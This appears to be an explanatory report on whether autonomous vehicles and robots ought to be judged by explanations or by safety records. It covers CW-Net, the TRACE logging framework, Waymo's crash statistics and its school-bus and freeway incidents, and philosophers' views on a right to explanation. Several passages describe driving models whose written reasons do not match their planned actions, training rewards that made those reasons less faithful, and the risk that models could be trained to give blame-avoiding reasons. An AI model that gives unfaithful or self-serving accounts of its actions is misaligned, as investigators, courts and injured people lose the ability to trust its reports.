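In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner wasn't taking the cyclist into account. The researchers could use CW-Net to rule out the planner as the cause, but they needed a follow-up analysis to find that a separate emergency braking system was stopping the car. An investigator would therefore need the safety system's log as well as the list of concepts.

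This is stronger evidence about causes than a sentence from Alpamayo, but the planner was an early experimental version with known gaps. CW-Net can report only the concepts that its developers chose. If the car brakes for an ambulance and the list has no such concept, CW-Net has to attribute the braking to another one. A concept's numerical value may also carry more information than its label suggests. The user studies found that people could predict the car's behaviour better, but they didn't test whether investigators could find the cause of a crash.

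### TRACE and its claim about the AI Act

TRACE, the framework in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, applies a similar idea to a whole robot. Four layers record which objects the robot detected and from which sensors, what it inferred from them, which actions it considered, and whether it carried out the chosen one. When a simulated warehouse robot stopped for a worker, TRACE logged the reason as "Pedestrian detected at 1.5m with collision risk 0.70". It also recorded that the robot would have slowed down instead if the distance had been 2 metres or more, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. An auditor can test these entries by changing the distance in a replay and checking whether the robot's behaviour matches them.

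The paper claims that TRACE satisfies Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the logging rule for high-risk systems. The evidence is a simulation of 500 decisions over 50 seconds of operation. The paper describes no learned model in this test, and its scores for rival methods are estimates because those methods were not run.

Its main result is that an independent engineer could reconstruct 98.1% of the decisions, but no engineer tried to. A decision counted as reconstructable if the log contained the action, the alternatives and a reason, so a false reason would have counted as much as a true one. The paper also reports 23 failures in 500, which is a success rate of 95.4%, not 98.1%. Its author, Cagri Temel, programmed the simulation to cut the reason short in 2% of cases and to fail to generate the "would have continued if" conditions in 2.5%, so these settings alone would produce roughly the lower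 rate.

None of this shows that a real robot with TRACE would comply with Article 12. The paper calls the records "immutable" but doesn't test whether anyone could alter them, and about 1% of them were missing. But Article 12 doesn't require logging rejected actions or the reasons for each movement, so a much simpler recorder might comply. TRACE would be more useful for finding causes than for complying with this article. It also needs modules that reveal their intermediate results, which an end-to-end model may not have.

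### What a written reason is worth to an investigator

Suppose a car with a model like Alpamayo hits a cyclist. The log contains the sentence "slow down for the cyclist ahead", but the planned path keeps the car at the same speed. The investigator has the images, the software and the random noise, and can replay the decision with one change at a time:

- **Erase the cyclist from the images.** If the sentence disappears, the part of the model that writes text had information about the cyclist.
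- **Replace the sentence with "keep the current speed" and leave the images alone.** If the path doesn't move any more than it does with a paraphrase, the sentence had no noticeable influence on it.
- **Keep the original sentence and erase the cyclist.** If the path changes, the cyclist's image affected it without going through the text.

The sentence is most useful as a lead, because it suggests which of many possible changes to try first. It is also some evidence of what information the system had. If a car's text mentioned a cyclist, the manufacturer would find it harder to argue that the car couldn't have detected one, though the investigator should check that there was a cyclist. A missing mention doesn't prove that the model missed the hazard. In about a tenth of the scenes with added hazards, Alpamayo-1.5 planned a path that responded appropriately but didn't give a matching reason.

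The reason Alpamayo states for an action should carry little weight as evidence of the cause until someone has tested it. A court could easily give it too much weight because it reads like a driver's statement. A driver who says "I braked for the cyclist" is at least trying to remember an event, whereas Alpamayo was rewarded in training for writing sentences that resemble a labeller's.

The text is still worth keeping. It takes up little space, since 40 tokens (about 200 bytes) ten times a second add up to less than 60 megabytes in an eight-hour shift. An engineer can quickly search a whole fleet's logs for "construction barrier", which nobody can do with unlabelled activations. Even unfaithful text can help reveal a fault when it contradicts the planned path. If the text describes the car yielding but the path doesn't slow it down, at least one of them is wrong, and a safety program could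 reduce the speed before anyone knows which.

The text can also help prevent accidents with robots. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the camera image and the first part of the text to predict whether the finished reasoning will be correct. It can then steer the text towards a better version before the robot acts, without access to the robot model's weights. For an audit, the recorder would have to keep both the original text and the correction, or the mistake the monitor caught would be missing from the log.

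If people relied more on the reasons these models state, manufacturers would have an incentive to train models to write reasons that avoid blame. NVIDIA's experiment shows how easily this could happen even without bad intent. Rewarding the text alone improved its grade but made it match the car's behaviour less closely. An auditor should therefore ask for the training rewards along with the log.

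## Waymo: deployment on crash statistics and a safety case

The reasons that driving models state are poor evidence of what caused their actions, so a regulator could instead ask for proof that the machine rarely hurts anyone. A self-driving car could then operate if its record showed that it was safe, whether or not anyone could explain its individual decisions. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the best such record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

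### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it has to file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. For human drivers, it uses police records and official estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. It then makes several adjustments:

- **Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Its own rate is 0.67. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.
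- **Location.** Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. The city average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does 70% of its driving downtown should face a benchmark of 4.8, so three crashes per million miles would be a good result for it, although the city average suggests otherwise.
- **Units.** If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. Waymo avoids this trap by counting crashed vehicles per mile on both sides.

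At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1,023 injury crashes. They were in about 182. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures are about 58 and three. An average could hide an increase in one kind of crash, but none of the published types shows one. These are the largest groups of injury crashes between vehicles or with people outside them, plus crashes with no other road user:

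| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least and make up nearly half of Waymo's total. They include cases where another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, because Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault.

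The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It is also not adjusted for the time of day. The figures therefore show that Waymo's cars are safer than the drivers now on those streets, but not that they are safer than a careful driver. The newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance, summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

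### Peer-reviewed and independent results

Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Their first comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended it to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and the largest reduction was again at intersections.

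The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reviewed the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to judge which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. It counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

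IIHS decided for itself what to count, and its result for injury crashes was within a percentage point of Waymo's current figure, which strongly supports that figure. But both analyses depend on crash reports and mileage from Waymo. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because the others don't publish their driverless miles and no federal rule requires them to. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

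### The safety case

A crash record exists only after cars are on the road, so Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether new software is ready. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal of the safety case as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo divides that goal by source of danger: the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, its driving behaviour, and the running of the service. It sets acceptance criteria for each and tests every candidate release against them.

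A safety case might start with the requirement that the car must not endanger children near a school bus. To meet it, the car must recognise the bus's flashing lights, stop, and stay stopped until the lights go off. The evidence would be results from simulation, a closed course and public roads, and the criterion would be a maximum failure rate. An auditor could challenge any part of this argument, for example by asking whether the simulations included the car approaching a bus from a side street.

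Simulation can also provide evidence about crashes that are too rare to wait for on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The safety case gives auditors a stated standard, which investigators lacked after the Tempe crash. However, Waymo writes the criteria and judges whether its software meets them, and no US federal authority has to approve the result. Under the new UN rules, an approval authority would assess the safety case. Waymo (2025) lists twelve criteria but acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build such a case.

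### What 271 million miles leave open

US drivers have a fatality rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This follows from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate. Waymo's total is just short of that distance and isn't free of deaths. In January 2025, one person died in San Francisco when a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. With one death, the 3 becomes 4.74 and the required distance rises to 435 million miles, or 578 million with two deaths.

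Those figures use a national average for all roads, which is a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo uses local benchmarks. It doesn't yet publish a separate result for deaths because it has too few miles for the result to be statistically significant.

The calculation also assumes that the same driver drove all the miles. Waymo pools every software release since it began, because splitting the data would make each part less conclusive. The fleet had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so it added about 50 million in the following three months. Suppose one release had driven all of those:

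| Outcome in 50 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Expected at Waymo's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 189 | 34 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 10 | 0.6 |
| Deaths, at the national average | 0.5 | Unknown |

Three months would be plenty of time to detect a doubling of injury crashes. It would be too short to learn much about deaths, since even a release as deadly as the average US driver would have a 58% chance of causing none in that time. Miles driven before an update are still some evidence of safety if the update changes little. An insurer might give them half weight, counting 271 million miles as 136 million, but choosing the weight requires knowing what the update changed.

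A new robot has no operating record, and often there is no human benchmark to compare it with. To show that its warehouse robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, a company needs three million hours without such an injury. A hundred robots each working 2,000 hours a year would take 15 years to reach that total, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

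Tests can reject a bad system much sooner than they can confirm a good one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a test track. The system had only six of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. A few thousand miles are enough to show that a system is this bad, but confirming that one is as good as a human driver would take about a thousand times as many.

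In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes collecting separate evidence for each new site and model update, including near misses, human interventions and failed updates. Safety and the ability to trace updates would be "gates", so good task performance could not compensate for failing either one. This is a sensible response to the shortage of miles, but someone still has to set the thresholds.

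### School buses: a fault with no crashes

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and opened an investigation in October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

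Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which companies report a defect. Its software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

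Waymo couldn't have found this fault from its crash statistics. The August release was in wide use for about two months, or some 16 million miles, in which about 11 injury crashes would be expected at Waymo's average rate. If a car had hit a child, the count would have risen to about 12. Waymo found the fault by looking at individual encounters with buses and noticing that illegal passes had become more common.

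Waymo named the release, the change and the rule that produced the wrong action, which largely explains why the cars drove on. But outsiders have only Waymo's account to rely on, and the violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

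To a bystander, this would have looked like the fault Waymo had just fixed. Only the record of the exchange showed that a person had given the car a wrong answer, which requires a different fix. The bus's cameras provided evidence independent of Waymo. They also showed five human drivers passing the same bus, so Waymo may well compare favourably with people even in this situation.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had done so. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the agency opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the 2025 update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March,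 according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

### Freeways: miles outside the statistics

The 82% figure covers surface streets only. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025 and considers its freeway mileage too small for a comparison.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault can occur even when a car detects the cones, so fixing it requires changing the software's priorities, while the second requires better perception. Waymo's update addressed both, but the public report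 doesn't show which fault each car had.

Freeway rides resumed on 25 June. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the fault. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

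The DMV had good reason to act without crash statistics. Several cars had repeated a dangerous mistake after the company reported a remedy, which suggests that the company hadn't fully understood the cause. Seven entries in one day also show why fleet statistics need care. Waymo's margins of error treat crashes as independent, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake when they meet the same arrangement of cones.

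A single event can lead to a recall or an investigation. Waymo recalled its software after one empty car encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. NHTSA also opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, which the statistics count as one of about 182 injury crashes.

### Should explanation be a condition of deployment?

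In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that careful tests of whether something works deserve more trust than an account of how it works. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also adopted treatments because the theory behind them was convincing, and later found that they did harm. By his reasoning, Waymo's 841 fewer injury crashes matter more than a readable explanation of each steering decision.

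An opponent could object that a driving system changes with each release, while an aspirin tablet stays the same. Drug trials also assign patients to treatments at random, which nobody did with Waymo's roads. But London asks for a system to be validated for its specific intended use. A drug that works in adults still needs evidence in children, and by the same standard a car with a good record on city streets still needs evidence on freeways. The construction-zone incidents are therefore a better argument against extending a record too far than against relying on records.

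*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that it is a double standard to demand more of an explanation from machines than from people. Nobody inspects a driver's brain before issuing a licence, and people often invent reasons for what they did. We expect people to explain their actions in terms of beliefs and goals, such as "I thought the bus was waiting for me to move". Waymo's explanation of the school-bus fault is almost exactly of this kind, and it was specific enough for engineers to act on.

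A human driver's mistake is confined to one car, but the August release put the same fault in about 3,000. That is the best argument for regulators to examine an automated driver more closely than a human one. Defenders of equal treatment can answer that one repair also reaches every car, but this helps only if the repair addresses the real cause.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the idea that people must choose between accurate models and understandable ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. For high-stakes uses, she wants models that people can read directly. Her main example is predicting rearrest, where a few rules about age, sex and past offences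 did about as well as a proprietary system that US courts used.

A camera image has a million pixels, though, rather than the few meaningful columns of a criminal record. Rudin has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with known examples, but recognising a bird is much easier than driving through San Francisco. The most relevant evidence for her side is CW-Net, the planner from Motional and MIT that has to choose a path based on readable concepts and performs within 1% of leading planners. It is still experimental, and the concepts come from a learned network whose workings remain opaque.

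Other philosophers start from the person who gets hurt. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need to understand the rules institutions apply to them in order to object, correct mistakes and plan their lives. She is mainly concerned with decisions about things like jobs and credit, but her argument extends to a pedestrian injured by a robotaxi. A low average crash rate doesn't explain why the car hit the pedestrian, who never agreed to bear the risk so that others would be safer.

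A defender of statistics can reply that the people who would have been in the other 841 crashes have claims too, even though nobody can name them. The EU's new liability rules also show that compensation doesn't require an explanation. This reply deals well with compensation but less well with respect for the victim, since the company could often tell her far more than it does. Even if nobody can explain the network, the company could tell her whether the car detected her, when it braked and whether a remote assistant was involved.

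### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Rudin's dispute with the defenders of opaque models is largely about facts. A company could test a readable planner and an opaque one in the same simulated crashes, then on the same streets. If the readable one had 1% more injury crashes, that would have meant about two more injury crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If requiring a readable planner had kept the service off the road, and people had driven those miles instead, there would have been about 841 more.

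Waymo could publish crash and violation rates for each release, so that outsiders could check how well one release's rates predict the next's. If the rates barely changed between releases, London's comparison with a tested drug would be stronger. Researchers could also plant faults in a driving system and give one group of engineers only crash statistics, a second group the logs as well, and a third a readable model. The time each group took to find and repair the faults would measure how much explanations contribute to safety.

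No experiment can determine what a company owes a pedestrian injured by its car. If trials showed that a readable planner led to exactly two more injury crashes in 271 million miles but let every victim learn why the car hit them, London would presumably choose the opaque planner. Someone who thinks victims have a right to an explanation could accept the same figures and choose the readable one.
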